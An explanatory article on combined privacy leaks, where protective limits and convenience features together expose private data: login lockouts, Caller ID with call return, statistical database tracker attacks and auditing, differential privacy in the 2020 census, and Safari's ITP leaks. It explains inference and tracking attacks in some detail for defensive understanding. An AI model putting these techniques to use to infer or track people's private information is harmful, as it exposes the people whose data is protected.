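# How safety limits and convenience features combine to leak protected information

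## How two reasonable design choices can leak together

A combined leak occurs when two or more parts of a system, one meant to protect people and another to make the system easier to use, together reveal private information. Each part may work as designed, and each may have passed its own review. Researchers have found such leaks in statistical databases, web browsers, encrypted connections and, more recently, products built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The telephone network had the problem earlier. A login page is the easiest example to follow.

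### A login page that gives away its members

Suppose patients log in to a clinic's website with an email address and a password. To stop strangers from guessing passwords, the site locks an account for an hour after five wrong attempts. It then displays a message explaining the lock so that patients aren't confused. An ordinary failed attempt produces the same message, "wrong email address or password", whether or not the address belongs to a patient, so that nobody can use the page to find out who is a patient.

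A stranger enters a neighbour's email address with five made-up passwords. If the neighbour is a patient, the site locks the account after the fifth failure and displays the lock message. If the neighbour is not a patient, there is no account to lock, so the site keeps displaying the usual "wrong email address or password" however many times the stranger tries. The stranger never logs in or sees a medical record, but learns whether the neighbour attends the clinic.

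The leak requires both the lock and the message about it. Without the lock, there would be no message to display. If the system locked accounts without saying so, the stranger would see the same words in either case, but a patient who mistyped five times and then remembered the right password would not understand why it failed.

The lock is a *safety limit*, a rule or mechanism that refuses, hides, filters or blocks something to protect people or information. The message is a *convenience feature*, a function that developers add to make a system easier, faster or more helpful to use. *Protected information* is whatever the system is supposed to keep from a given person. In this example, the system should keep the neighbours from learning that the patient has an account, though she can know this herself.

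An *observable* is anything an outsider can notice about a system's behaviour. The lock message is one, and a slightly slower response for real accounts would be another. An *oracle* is a system whose observables let an outsider answer questions about protected information, often one yes or no at a time. The clinic's login page is an unintended oracle for whether an address has an account.

The answer gets out through a *side channel*, which is any route other than the output meant to carry the information. The term comes from cryptography and often refers to physical traces such as a chip's power consumption or the time a calculation takes. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi et al., 2023) points out that it also covers leaks through auxiliary functions such as error messages. The clinic's lock message is this kind of leak, since the stranger needs no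 special equipment, only the page that everyone else sees.

### Counting a leak in bits

Leaks are usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reaction with only two possible forms, such as "lock message" or "no lock message", can therefore reveal at most one bit each time.

Small answers add up quickly if an outsider can choose the questions well. If each yes-or-no question halves the remaining possibilities, ten answers reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. In general, *n* yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so identifying one of *N* takes at least log₂ *N* answers, rounded up. A four-digit PIN, with 10,000 possible values, needs 14 answers. Reactions with more than two forms can reveal more. For example, a delay that an outsider can reliably sort into 16 lengths gives up to four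 bits at a time.

The words "at most" matter, because an answer that the outsider already expected gives away little. If a question has probability *p* of a yes, the average information in the answer is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, which reaches one only when *p* is a half. Say that one address in a hundred belongs to a patient of the clinic. The average test then yields about 0.08 bits, since the stranger nearly always gets the "no" that was likely anyway. The occasional "yes" is worth log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. A low average can therefore coexist with a serious disclosure about the few people who are actually patients.

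The login page is also an inefficient oracle, because the stranger can ask about only one address at a time. Finding the only patient among 1,024 neighbours could take 1,023 tests of five attempts each, whereas ten answers would be enough if the stranger could ask about whole groups and halve the field each time. This gives some protection in practice, and a burst of locked accounts might alert the clinic, but it doesn't protect the person whose address the stranger tries first. The number of bits leaked doesn't measure harm either, since one bit about a clinic may matter more to somebody than a thousand bits about their taste in music.

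### The feature interaction problem

Telephone engineers long ago named this kind of problem "feature interaction". Computer-controlled exchanges, which arrived in the 1960s, let telephone companies sell additions to ordinary calling. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, calls each such addition a feature, and defines a feature interaction as any way in which features modify or influence one another in determining the system's overall behavior.

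*Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, described working out these influences as a significant task because exchanges already had so many features. It proposed going through those features one by one whenever a new one was added. In *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (1993), Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues at Bellcore, a telephone research company, sorted known examples by cause and called the problem a major roadblock to introducing new features quickly in a market with several suppliers. A regular series of workshops on the subject had started in 1992.

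Most of the textbook examples are nuisances. If a customer has both call waiting and a feature that forwards calls when the line is busy, it is unclear which should handle a second call. *Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a review of the field, also describes a case in which a limit fails. Person A's screening feature blocks calls from A's telephone to C, but person B forwards calls to C. When A rings B, the call goes through to C, so the screening fails even though neither feature has malfunctioned.

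No secret gets out in that case, but one does in an email version Zave describes. Bob corresponds with Alice through an anonymous remailer, a service that hides his address behind an alias and forwards her messages to his real mailbox. He then goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to the alias, the remailer forwards her message and the automatic reply goes directly to her from Bob's real address, so she learns who he is without trying to. The remailer is the safety limit, and the automatic reply is the convenience feature.

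### A withheld number on the telephone bill

The clearest telephone example, which reached the regulators, involves Caller ID, a feature that displays the number of an incoming call. American telephone companies were introducing it in the early 1990s, and regulators wanted callers to be able to withhold their numbers. Dialling *67 before a call became the standard way to do this. The caller's exchange still sent the number with the call, along with a marker showing that the caller wanted privacy, and the receiving exchange was supposed to keep the number off the display.

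Companies were also selling automatic callback, or call return. The exchange kept the number of the last incoming call in a memory slot attached to the customer's line. The customer could dial a short code, commonly *69, to ring that number back without knowing what it was.

A woman who has left a violent partner might call him with her number withheld. His display shows no number, but if he dials *69, the exchange retrieves her number from its memory and calls her back. If the phone company charges for that call and itemises its bills, her full number can appear on his next bill.

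The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *Text of Ohio decree on Caller ID* (1992) noted that blocking had no effect on automatic callback, which could disclose the caller's number where Ohio Bell charged by usage and itemized calls. To sell the service, Ohio Bell would have to take measures to preserve callers' privacy.

National rules came later. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates interstate telephone service in the United States. Its *Calling Number Identification Service* (1995) required companies to ensure that their number-based services neither revealed a withheld number nor used it to let the person called contact the caller. Several of the regional Bell companies objected to disabling call return for private calls. They argued that calling somebody back did not reveal the number, at least "unless and until it is displayed on the call return customer's bill". BellSouth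 estimated that upgrading its network would cost at least $16 million, and warned that emergency staff might be unable to call back someone who had been cut off.

The FCC's *Rules and Policies Regarding Calling Number Identification Service* (1997) rejected the objection. It gave companies six months to block call return for callers who had asked for privacy, and noted in response to the point about emergencies that emergency services were already exempt. It also prohibited billing practices that revealed a withheld number or name to the person called. The 1995 regulation covered only number-based "services". The corrected version in force in July 2026, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition, as *Delivery requirements and privacy restrictions*, covers those services "and billing practices".

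Both regulators reasoned from how the services worked, not from an actual case in which a bill had exposed a caller. The risk is therefore well documented, but the evidence of how often it caused harm is weaker.

### Why a review of one part at a time misses it

The telephone leak happened only when number withholding, call return and itemised billing were all present. Even checking these features two at a time could have missed that the number would be printed on the bill. Withholding and call return together let the partner ring her back, which the FCC considered a problem in itself, but they don't show him her number. Withholding and itemised billing don't obviously conflict, because his bill ordinarily lists the calls he makes, not those he receives. Call return and itemised billing work well together, since a customer who pays for a returned call can check the charge.

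Checking every combination of features soon becomes a lot of work. In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) looked at eight common telephone features, which form 28 pairs. Engineers had already had to specify 37 interactions across 20 of those pairs. Eight features also form 56 groups of three, while forty features would form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Calder and colleagues concluded that neither manual inspection nor simple testing could in general cope with this growth.

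The way organisations build software makes things worse. Different developers usually add features at different times, Calder and colleagues observe, and usually develop and test them in isolation. At the clinic, a security engineer might check that the lock stops password guessing, while a designer checks that patients understand the message. Both checks succeed. They would succeed just as well if the two people ran them together, because the lock still stops guessing and patients still understand the message. What has failed is a third requirement, that strangers should not learn who is a patient, and that requirement belongs to neither part. Somebody has to write it down as a requirement on the whole site before any test can catch the failure. (Theorists have also shown formally that joining secure parts need not give a secure whole.)

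The same gap has reappeared in machine learning. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that most methods for protecting privacy assume a model exists "in a vacuum", when companies surround it with filters and other components that can also leak information. They call for an analysis of the whole system. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, make a similar point about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through other software. In their hypothetical example, an agent can read a calendar, move events and send email. When a user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an explanation that includes the nature of the appointment. The example has no attacker and no safety limit, so it isn't strictly a combined leak, but someone reviewing only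 the calendar functions or only the email function would have found nothing wrong.

A reviewer can't forbid all interactions between parts, because some are useful and a few protect privacy. Zave gives the example of a doctor who telephones patients from home. One feature displays her professional number instead of her home number, and another forwards any call made to the professional number to wherever she is. A patient who calls back reaches the doctor without learning her home number.

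## Statistical databases that refuse questions about small groups

A hospital might let researchers get totals and averages from its staff records without letting them see what any one person earns. A researcher describes a group, such as "women over fifty", and the system returns the number of people in it or the sum of their salaries. Computer scientists call this a statistical database. Its convenience feature is that researchers can define any group, since nobody can list in advance every comparison they will need.

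The safety limit is a rule on group size. The system refuses to give the total salary for a group of one because that total is the person's salary. It must also refuse questions about very large groups. If it gave the total for all 100 staff and the total for the 99 who aren't the chief surgeon, the difference would be the chief surgeon's salary. Suppose the hospital's system answers only questions about groups of 5 to 95 people.

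### Subtracting one answer from another

Suppose a colleague wants to know what the hospital's only female radiologist earns. The system refuses a question about female radiologists because the group is too small. So the colleague asks about all the women and learns that there are 12, who earn 960,000 in total. The colleague then asks about the women who are not radiologists and learns that there are 11, who earn 870,000 in total. The system answers both questions because both groups are well above the minimum size. The counts differ by one, which confirms that the second group leaves out only the radiologist, so the 90,000 difference between the totals is her salary.

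Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), analysed this attack, which Jan Schlorer of the University of Ulm had first described for counts. Their "tracker" is the group that the questioner subtracts, here the women who are not radiologists. In general, if a description *C* fits one person and splits into two parts, *A* and *B* ("woman" and "radiologist"), the tracker *T* is everyone who fits *A* but not *B*. Writing *q* for any count or total, the hidden value is

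*q*(*C*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

The method also reveals other facts about the same person. To find out whether the radiologist took sick leave last year, the colleague can ask how many women either are not radiologists or took sick leave. The answer is 12 if she did and 11 if she didn't. If the groups are too small to get an answer, the colleague can add the same unrelated people to both groups, and they cancel out in the subtraction.

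The size rule works as designed, but it fails to protect the radiologist because users can choose groups that overlap almost completely. If the hospital allowed questions only about fixed blocks of several staff members each, subtraction could isolate a block but never a person, as Denning and colleagues pointed out. However, researchers could no longer make comparisons that cut across the blocks.

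### One tracker for the whole database

An attacker using the method above needs a new tracker for each target and must know enough about the target to build it. The paper's main contribution was the *general tracker*, a single group that works against everybody in the database. If the database holds *n* records and the smallest permitted group has *k* people, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members can be a general tracker. At the hospital, that means any group of 10 to 90 people, including the 12 women.

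Suppose the colleague now wants the salary of the hospital's only chaplain, and doesn't know whether the chaplain is a man or a woman. The colleague asks for the total salary of everyone who is a woman or the chaplain, and then of everyone who is a man or the chaplain. Between them, these two groups include every employee once and the chaplain twice. Subtracting the total for all staff leaves the chaplain's salary. The system won't give the total for all 100 staff directly, but the colleague can get it by adding the women's total to the men's. In symbols,

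*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − [*q*(*T*) + *q*(not *T*)].

The margin of 2*k* keeps these questions answerable, because adding up to four people to a group of at most 90 can't take it past 95.

Denning and colleagues proved that a general tracker must exist whenever *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 classes that a user can tell apart. For the hospital, 11 different job titles are enough. The proof starts with 20 employees, including at least one from each of 11 job titles. Eleven positive whole numbers that add up to 20 can always be divided into two sets that each add up to 10, so some of the job titles account for exactly ten of the 20 employees. The group of everyone with those titles then has at least ten members and leaves out at least ten people, which makes it a general tracker.

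The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With *k* = 2, a database of eight records in two classes of four has a general tracker, while one with classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 has none.

The paper's broader claim, that almost all databases have a general tracker, has weaker support than the theorem. It relies partly on a probability estimate that assumes people are spread evenly and independently over the classes, and partly on Schlorer's finding that ten or fewer characteristics could single out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database. The paper acknowledged that no definitive study had measured how hard trackers were to find in real databases, but predicted that guessing would find them quickly.

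A stricter size limit doesn't solve the problem. Once *k* exceeds a quarter of the records, no general tracker can exist, but a method that uses a pair of groups still works until *k* reaches a third. Individual trackers usually work even beyond that. If the hospital answered only questions about groups of 34 to 66 people, the colleague could add the same 30 men to both of the original questions and compare groups of 42 and 41. The comparison would still reveal the radiologist's salary, while honest researchers could no longer study most of the groups they wanted to. The paper concluded that complete secrecy was incompatible with exact statistics about arbitrary groups, and that designers would have to relax one or the other.

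### When the refusal gives the answer away

An obvious fix is for the system to keep a record of its answers. A program called an auditor then checks whether each new answer, combined with the earlier ones, would expose someone's information. After giving the total for the 12 women, it would refuse to give the total for the 11. This prevents the subtraction, but the refusal itself can reveal information.

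Suppose three people have confidential numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. The system has already answered that the largest of the three is 9, and a user now asks for the larger of *a* and *b*. If either is 9, the answer is 9, and the auditor allows it because *c* could still be anything up to 9. If both are smaller, the answer would reveal that *c* is 9, so the auditor refuses. But it refuses only in that case, so a user who knows the rule can conclude from the refusal that *c* is 9.

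The refusal exposed *c*, the value at risk, while protecting the larger of *a* and *b*, which didn't need it. If no two numbers are the same and each of the three was equally likely to be the 9, the the chance of a refusal was one in three, and it conveys log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of information. That is enough to reveal the exact value of *c* because the first answer had already given the number 9 and left open only which of the three it was.

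A single refusal can expose more than one person. *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, illustrates this with a question about a sum followed by one about a maximum. Suppose three people's numbers add up to 15, and the user then asks for the largest. It can't be less than 5, or the sum would fall short. If it is more than 5, the auditor would allow the question, because the answer wouldn't reveal which person has which number. A refusal therefore means that the largest is 5, so all three numbers are 5.

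Designers of earlier auditors had missed this. According to Krishnaram Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, an attacker could use some of those auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in the data.

### Refusals that the user could have predicted

As a remedy, *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposed that the auditor decide whether to answer a new question without looking at the true answer. An auditor is *simulatable* if a program with no access to the data could make the same decisions from the new question, the questions asked so far and the answers already given.

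The auditor checks every possible answer that is consistent with its earlier ones, and refuses if any of them would expose somebody, even if that answer isn't the true one. In the example, the user already knows that the largest of *a*, *b* and *c* is 9. If the largest of *a* and *b* is also 9, answering is harmless, but if it is 7, answering would reveal that *c* is 9. Since 7 is possible, the auditor refuses even when the true answer is 9.

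This works because the user could have run the same check at home. The history determines the decision completely, so learning the decision adds nothing to the history:

Pr[data | history, refusal] = Pr[data | history].

When the auditor does allow a question, every possible answer has already passed the check, so the true one can't expose anybody either.

The drawback of the simulatable auditor is that it also refuses harmless questions, and how many depends on the kind of question. If three people are equally likely to have the largest number, the answer about *a* and *b* would be harmless two times out of three. The old auditor would give the answer in those cases, but the simulatable auditor always refuses.

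For sums, a simulatable auditor may not have to refuse any extra questions. If salaries could be any number, whether a set of totals reveals one person's salary depends only on who belongs to each group, not on the amounts. An auditor can therefore check sums without looking at the salaries, so its refusals are already simulatable. (This assumes that group membership isn't secret. If it is, refusing to answer about "women who are not radiologists" may itself reveal that only one woman is a radiologist.) *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) examined how often an auditor for sums would have to refuse, and its initial results suggested that refusals would be rare on large databases.

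That encouraging result concerns only exact values. An auditor that prevents only exact disclosure would still let a user work out that the radiologist earns between 89,000 and 91,000. Kenthapadi's thesis therefore also gives a probabilistic definition, which covers partial disclosure.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a different approach, in which the auditor works out everything that each refusal reveals and uses it, along with the earlier answers, to check the next question. The drawback is the computation required, since the auditor has to solve a series of optimisation problems.

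Any auditor that relies on query history also has trouble with users who cooperate. One user can ask about the 12 women and another about 11 of them, and neither has a suspicious record. To be safe, the auditor must treat all users as one, so it may refuse a researcher's question today because of questions a stranger asked last year.

### Adding noise instead of refusing

The other way to resolve the conflict that Denning and colleagues identified is to give up exact answers. Statisticians had long considered altering results slightly at random, and Denning and Schlorer discussed such "noise" as a way to protect individuals in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983). With simple versions, as *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes, a user can reduce the noise by repeating the question and averaging the answers. If the system draws fresh noise each time, averaging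 a hundred answers reduces the typical error to a tenth.

What was missing was a way to measure how much protection a given amount of noise provides. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith supplied one in 2006 with *differential privacy*. Take two databases, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except for one person's record. A randomised method *M* of producing answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

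Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values are stricter. At ε = 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1, and at ε = 1 by at most about 2.7. If a result has a 10 percent chance of appearing with the radiologist's record in the database, then at ε = 1 it has a chance of roughly 4 to 27 percent without it. Somebody who sees the result can't be confident that her record was there, however much they know about everybody else.

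The definition doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. If the database shows that radiologists are well paid, anyone can infer that a particular radiologist probably is too, even if she left her record out. The definition also assumes that changing one person's record doesn't change anyone else's, but a preliminary step such as removing duplicates can make that assumption false.

The standard method for numerical answers calculates the most that one person could change the true result, then adds random noise in proportion to that amount divided by ε. One person changes a count by at most one, so counts need little noise, but salary totals need much more. If the hospital caps salaries at 200,000 for this purpose and sets ε at 1, the noise on each total has a standard deviation, or typical size, of about 283,000. A colleague who subtracts one noisy total from the other gets a useless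 result, because it is the radiologist's 90,000 plus an error that is typically 400,000.

The noise also makes the answer less accurate for a researcher who only wants the average salary of the 12 women. The true average is 80,000, and the noise shifts it by about 24,000 either way. With 12,000 women, the same noise would shift the average by only about 24. Differential privacy therefore works much better for large populations than for small ones.

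Repeated questions still weaken the protection, but at a known rate. In the basic version, the values of ε add up, so ten questions at 0.1 give the same guarantee as one at 1. The operator can set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when users reach it. This refusal depends only on the questions asked so far, which makes it simulatable.

*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) uses a newer definition of differential privacy, due to Mahloujifar and colleagues, that compares the real output with that of a simulator which never sees the protected details. If the two are almost indistinguishable, the output can reveal very little about those details. Simulatable auditing also uses a simulator, but it requires an exact match and only for the decision to refuse, whereas the newer definition allows an approximate match and applies to everything the system releases.

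### Noise in the 2020 United States census

The United States Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, the method's best-known official use. Federal law requires the bureau to keep people anonymous in what it publishes. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) explains that the bureau added noise to the detailed demographic figures that states use to draw voting districts. It added none to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets in Congress.

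The loudest complaint about accuracy came in October 2025, when Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claimed that a "privacy" formula had scrambled the data, miscounted 14 states and given Democrats extra seats. Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* (2026) includes a response from Steven Ruggles, who directs IPUMS, a large population database at the University of Minnesota. He said that nothing about differential privacy could possibly affect the division of seats. The state totals contain no noise, so the senator's argument fails whatever one thinks of the method.

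Complaints about local figures are harder to dismiss entirely, because the bureau did change those figures. The basic method adds noise of the same size to a count whether it covers 20 people or 20 million, so the relative error is greatest in the smallest places. Some critics say this distorts individual congressional districts. Experts told Talking Points Memo that this claim was baseless too, and Ruggles described the adjustments as very small.

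In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned it from using "noise infusion". A spokesperson said that indiscriminate use of the method had undermined confidence in the department's figures, but did not respond when NPR, the American public broadcaster, asked for examples. According to Millennium Post's *The legal challenges*, the 2020 figures still stand, but a lawsuit led by America First Legal, a conservative legal group, seeks to have them revised and to keep the bureau's privacy methods out of the 2030 census.

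The order leaves the bureau with two options, publishing coarser statistics or withholding some. Both resemble the hospital's limit on group size, and the same subtraction could defeat both if the bureau publishes exact totals for overlapping groups. John Abowd, formerly the bureau's chief scientist, told NPR that coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail "drastically" and that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reported that bureau officials conceded in August that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data.

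## Safari's tracking protection and the browsing habits it revealed

Early query auditors leaked confidential data because their refusals depended on it. Safari, Apple's web browser, later had a similar weakness. In 2017 Apple introduced Intelligent Tracking Prevention (ITP), which used each person's browsing to identify domains that might be tracking them, and limited what those domains received. Other websites could detect these limits and use them to infer which sites the person had visited.

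### How the protection learned

A web page can load images, adverts and scripts from domains other than its own. A news site might fetch its photos from one company and its adverts from another. This is the convenience feature in this case, and it also makes tracking possible. When the browser requests an advert, it may send a cookie, a short piece of text that lets the advertiser's server recognise the browser, and a referrer, the address of the page that the person is reading. If a shop and a recipe site both load adverts from the same company, that company can tell that one person visited both. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention*, in which Apple's engineers announced the feature, reported that some popular websites had over 70 such trackers. (WebKit is the engine that Safari uses to load and display pages.)

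Intelligent Tracking Prevention (ITP) was the safety limit. Safari counted, on the user's device, how many websites loaded something from a given domain. A machine-learning model decided whether to add the domain to a list, but in tests by Google's security engineers, three websites were consistently enough for a domain to be added. Whenever another site loaded something from a listed domain, Safari removed the cookies from the request and shortened the referrer, so that the address of a particular pushchair's page in an online shop became just the address of the shop. Domains that weren't on the list could still receive cookies and the full referrer.

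The first version of Safari's tracking protection let a listed domain use its cookies for 24 hours after a person visited it directly, so that people could still use an account on one site to sign in to another. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention 2.0* removed this exception, so by 2019 the restriction applied as soon as a domain was listed.

Firefox restricted domains on a ready-made list of known trackers, and *There's No Trick, Its Just a Simple Trick*, a 2020 comparison of browsers, pointed out that this protection depended heavily on how accurate and complete the list was. Safari built its list from each user's browsing, so it could catch a tracker that nobody had catalogued. But this also made the list a rough summary of the user's browsing since they last cleared their history.

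### How a website could read the list

Four Google engineers, including Janc and Kotowicz, found the problem during a routine security review and reported it to Apple in August 2019. They published their findings in January 2020 in *Information Leaks via Safari’s Intelligent Tracking Prevention*.

A website could easily test whether a domain it owned was on Safari's list by checking whether cookies arrived. It couldn't observe requests to somebody else's server, but it could detect whether an image from that server had loaded. The engineers therefore gave their own page an address about 16,000 characters long and had it load a small image from the domain they were testing. If the domain was not on the list, Safari sent the whole address as the referrer, the server rejected the request as too large, and the image failed to load. If the domain was on the list, Safari shortened the address and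 the image loaded.

They tried this on more than 100 domains, and it worked on all of them. They also described several alternatives, such as requesting a file that only logged-in users can open. That request fails if Safari has removed the login cookie. Any website could use these methods to check whether a domain was on the list, one domain at a time.

A website could also add domains to the list. Safari could not distinguish an image that a page needed from one that its owner had included to affect the count. Anyone with three domains could make each one load something from a fourth, and Safari would list the fourth.

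### Five ways to use it

Janc and colleagues described five attacks. The simplest was to read a user's list and draw conclusions about them from the domains on it. Readers of Polish news sites had agora.pl on their lists, people in Switzerland had google.ch, and visitors to certain adult sites had a domain that served those sites. The combination of listed domains could also act as a fingerprint, letting two unrelated websites recognise the same visitor.

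The second attack revealed visits to a single website, even when the domain being checked wasn't yet on the list. Suppose a bank keeps its images on a separate domain that no other website uses. An attacker loads an image from that domain on one of its own sites, then on another, and checks the list after each load. If the domain appears after two loads, one other website had already used it, so the user has visited the bank; if it takes three, they haven't. Counting loads separates four cases (no earlier websites, one, two, or at least three), so it can reveal up to two bits about a domain, while a simple check reveals one. It also leaves the domain on the list, so the attacker can't repeat the count until the user clears their history.

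The third attack used the list to replace the cookies that ITP removed. An attacker could register 32 domains, choose a random 32-digit binary number for each new visitor, and put on the list only those domains that matched a 1. Any website carrying the attacker's code could later read the number back. Thirty-two binary digits are enough to distinguish about 4.3 billion people. Reading the number from many websites would eventually have put all 32 domains on the list and erased it, but Safari ignored pages open for less than about five seconds, so the attacker could read the number without changing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, states that any browser function that stores even one bit could serve as a hidden cookie.

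The fourth attack aimed to disrupt a service. Some services use two domains, and pages on one load material from the other using the user's login cookie. An attacker could put the second domain on the list, so that Safari removed the cookie and the request failed. The service might then stop working until the user cleared their history. If the failed request performed a security check, the attacker could have disabled it.

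The fifth attack exposed information about private content. For example, a photo service might store pictures on a separate domain and load them only when a search finds a match. The attacker loads material from the picture domain on two of its own sites, one short of the threshold of three. It then opens the service's search page in the victim's browser with a chosen word, such as the name of an illness. The domain appears on the list only if the victim has matching photos, because loading them brings the count to three.

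The search attack had the most serious consequences of the five but was probably also the hardest to carry out. Safari counted each website only once. If the victim had already looked at photos on the service, that visit would have counted, and the attacker's two loads would have put the domain on the list before any search. A successful search also put the domain on the list, so the attacker couldn't reuse it until the victim cleared their history. The report linked to demonstrations of the other four attacks but not this one.

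### Apple's fixes and the argument about them

In December 2019, Apple changed Safari to shorten the referrer on every request to another domain, whether or not that domain was on the list. This defeated the test with the long address, because the server received the same short referrer in both cases. In *Preventing Tracking Prevention Tracking*, WebKit thanked Google and accepted that a protection that treats some domains differently can itself be used for tracking.

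The change to cookies was less complete. Safari blocked all cookies for other domains while the user was on a website they had never clicked, tapped or typed on. Once they had interacted with the site, Safari again used the list to decide which of those cookies to block.

WebKit's engineers argued that an attacker still couldn't learn whether somebody else's domain was on the list. A missing cookie might mean that Safari had blocked it, but the person might also never have visited the domain, or the cookie might have expired. The attacker therefore can't be certain why a cookie is missing, but its absence can still make one explanation more likely, and a cookie that does arrive shows that Safari hasn't restricted the domain. The argument also doesn't apply to domains that the attacker owns, as in the 32-domain scheme, because the attacker knows whether it set a cookie there.

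Justin Schuh, an engineering director for Google's Chrome, a competitor to Safari, publicly objected to Apple's changes in January 2020. According to iMore's *A Google engineer says Apple's Intelligent Tracking Prevention issue has not been fixed*, he wrote that they "didn't fix the reported issues" and that Apple's habit of adding stored state to fight tracking often made matters worse. Schuh was not one of the report's four authors, who wrote more mildly that Apple had addressed "a number of the issues". Their warning that small fixes would leave the underlying problem in place was about workarounds they had suggested themselves, such as varying the number of websites needed to list a domain.

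In *Curious case of privacy bug in Intelligent Tracking Prevention*, Olejnik (2020) independently tested the demonstrations. They worked on his old iPhone running iOS 12.4.4 but not on iOS 13.3, which contained the December changes. He could not find a definitive statement from either side on whether Apple had fully fixed the problem. His results don't contradict Schuh's objection, because Apple had dealt with the long referrers used by the demonstrations that read other companies' domains, but the list could still affect cookies. Olejnik doubted that anyone had used the attacks in practice, since few people knew about them, but there was no way to be sure.

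### Did treating everyone alike stop the leak?

Janc and colleagues had suggested two deeper remedies. Apple could give all Safari users the same list, which might catch fewer trackers, or apply the restrictions to every domain, which might break too many websites. Apple chose the second. Safari began blocking cookies on all requests to other domains by default on 24 March 2020, according to MacRumors' *Safari in New Versions of iOS and macOS Includes Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking* (2020). A site that needs its cookies while embedded in another can request them through the Storage Access API, a set of browser functions that lets the user decide. The change was smaller than it sounds because Safari was already blocking most of these cookies, according to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*.

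Uniform treatment stopped the leak through cookies and referrers. Safari's default response is now the same whatever is on the list, so a website can predict it without knowing anything about the user. In query auditing, such a decision is called simulatable. The change also closed an older leak, unrelated to ITP, that let a website work out which other sites a visitor was logged in to by loading material from them.

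Apple kept the list, however, and Safari still uses it in several ways, according to WebKit's description as of December 2025. Safari deletes the stored data of listed domains that the person hasn't interacted with for 30 days of browser use. It also flags saved files from listed domains and downloads them again after seven days to check for changes. In principle, a domain's owner might notice an unexpected second download and infer that the domain was listed. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. XS-Leaks Wiki's *Stateful Browser Features* (2020), a reference for security researchers, describes the problem as fixed because ITP now treats every site as a tracker. That is true of the behaviour the original attacks exploited, but the evidence doesn't show that it is true of Safari as a whole.

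Privacy Badger, a browser extension from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), had the same weakness, but EFF chose the other remedy. The extension also learned from each user's browsing and began blocking a tracker after seeing it on three websites. Google's engineers reported the problem in February 2020, and by October EFF had switched off this learning by default and given all users one list, compiled by an automated browser that visits thousands of popular sites. Websites can still detect that Privacy Badger has blocked a domain, but the result is now the same for everyone with the default settings. The shared list misses trackers on less popular sites, so EFF let users turn the learning back on, arguing that the remaining risk was serious but that trackers already had easier methods.

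Artur Janc, one of the Google engineers, warned more broadly about browsers that change their behaviour based on data gathered on the user's device. PortSwigger's *Tracking prevention trips up on its own shoelaces* quotes him as saying that if websites can observe the changes, "you're going to have a bad time". The concern extended to Privacy Budget, an anti-tracking idea from Google's Chrome team.

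### Chrome's filter against injected scripts

Google had already removed one protection from Chrome, the XSS Auditor, partly because of a leak that Schuh considered of the same kind. Chrome had included the Auditor since 2010 to guard against a form of cross-site scripting in which an attacker sends the victim a link to a trusted website with code hidden in the address. If the website copies the address into its page without making the code harmless, the victim's browser runs the code as though it were part of the website.

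The Auditor blocked a page if the same script appeared in both the request and the page that came back. But it couldn't tell whether the script had come from the address or had been on the page all along, so an attacker could use it to test guesses. If a shop's account page contained a script with the customer's account number, a hostile website could open that page in a frame, a window embedded in its own page, and add the same script with a guessed number to the address. The Auditor would then block the page only if the guess was right.

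The attack works only if the hostile website can detect the blocking. *XSS Auditor*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says that the developers had fixed most of the known ways to detect it, but that quirks in the rules separating websites might still make detection possible.

When the Auditor removed only the suspicious script, a hostile website could make it disable one of the page's genuine scripts, possibly one the page needed for its own security. Braun explained in *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack* that the website could do this by copying the genuine script into the address. According to PortSwigger's *The age of browser XSS filters is over*, Chrome switched from removing scripts to blocking whole pages, and later switched back because the leaks from blocking were so hard to fix.

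Sepez (2019), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, gave other Chrome developers Google's reasons for removing the Auditor. He wrote that there were many ways around it, that it stopped some legitimate sites from working, that there was nothing good to do once it had detected something, and that it leaked information between sites. Fixing all the leaks had "proven difficult". The developers disabled the Auditor in August 2019 and removed it from Chrome 78. The leak was one of several reasons, and the Auditor might have had stronger defenders if it had stopped more attacks.

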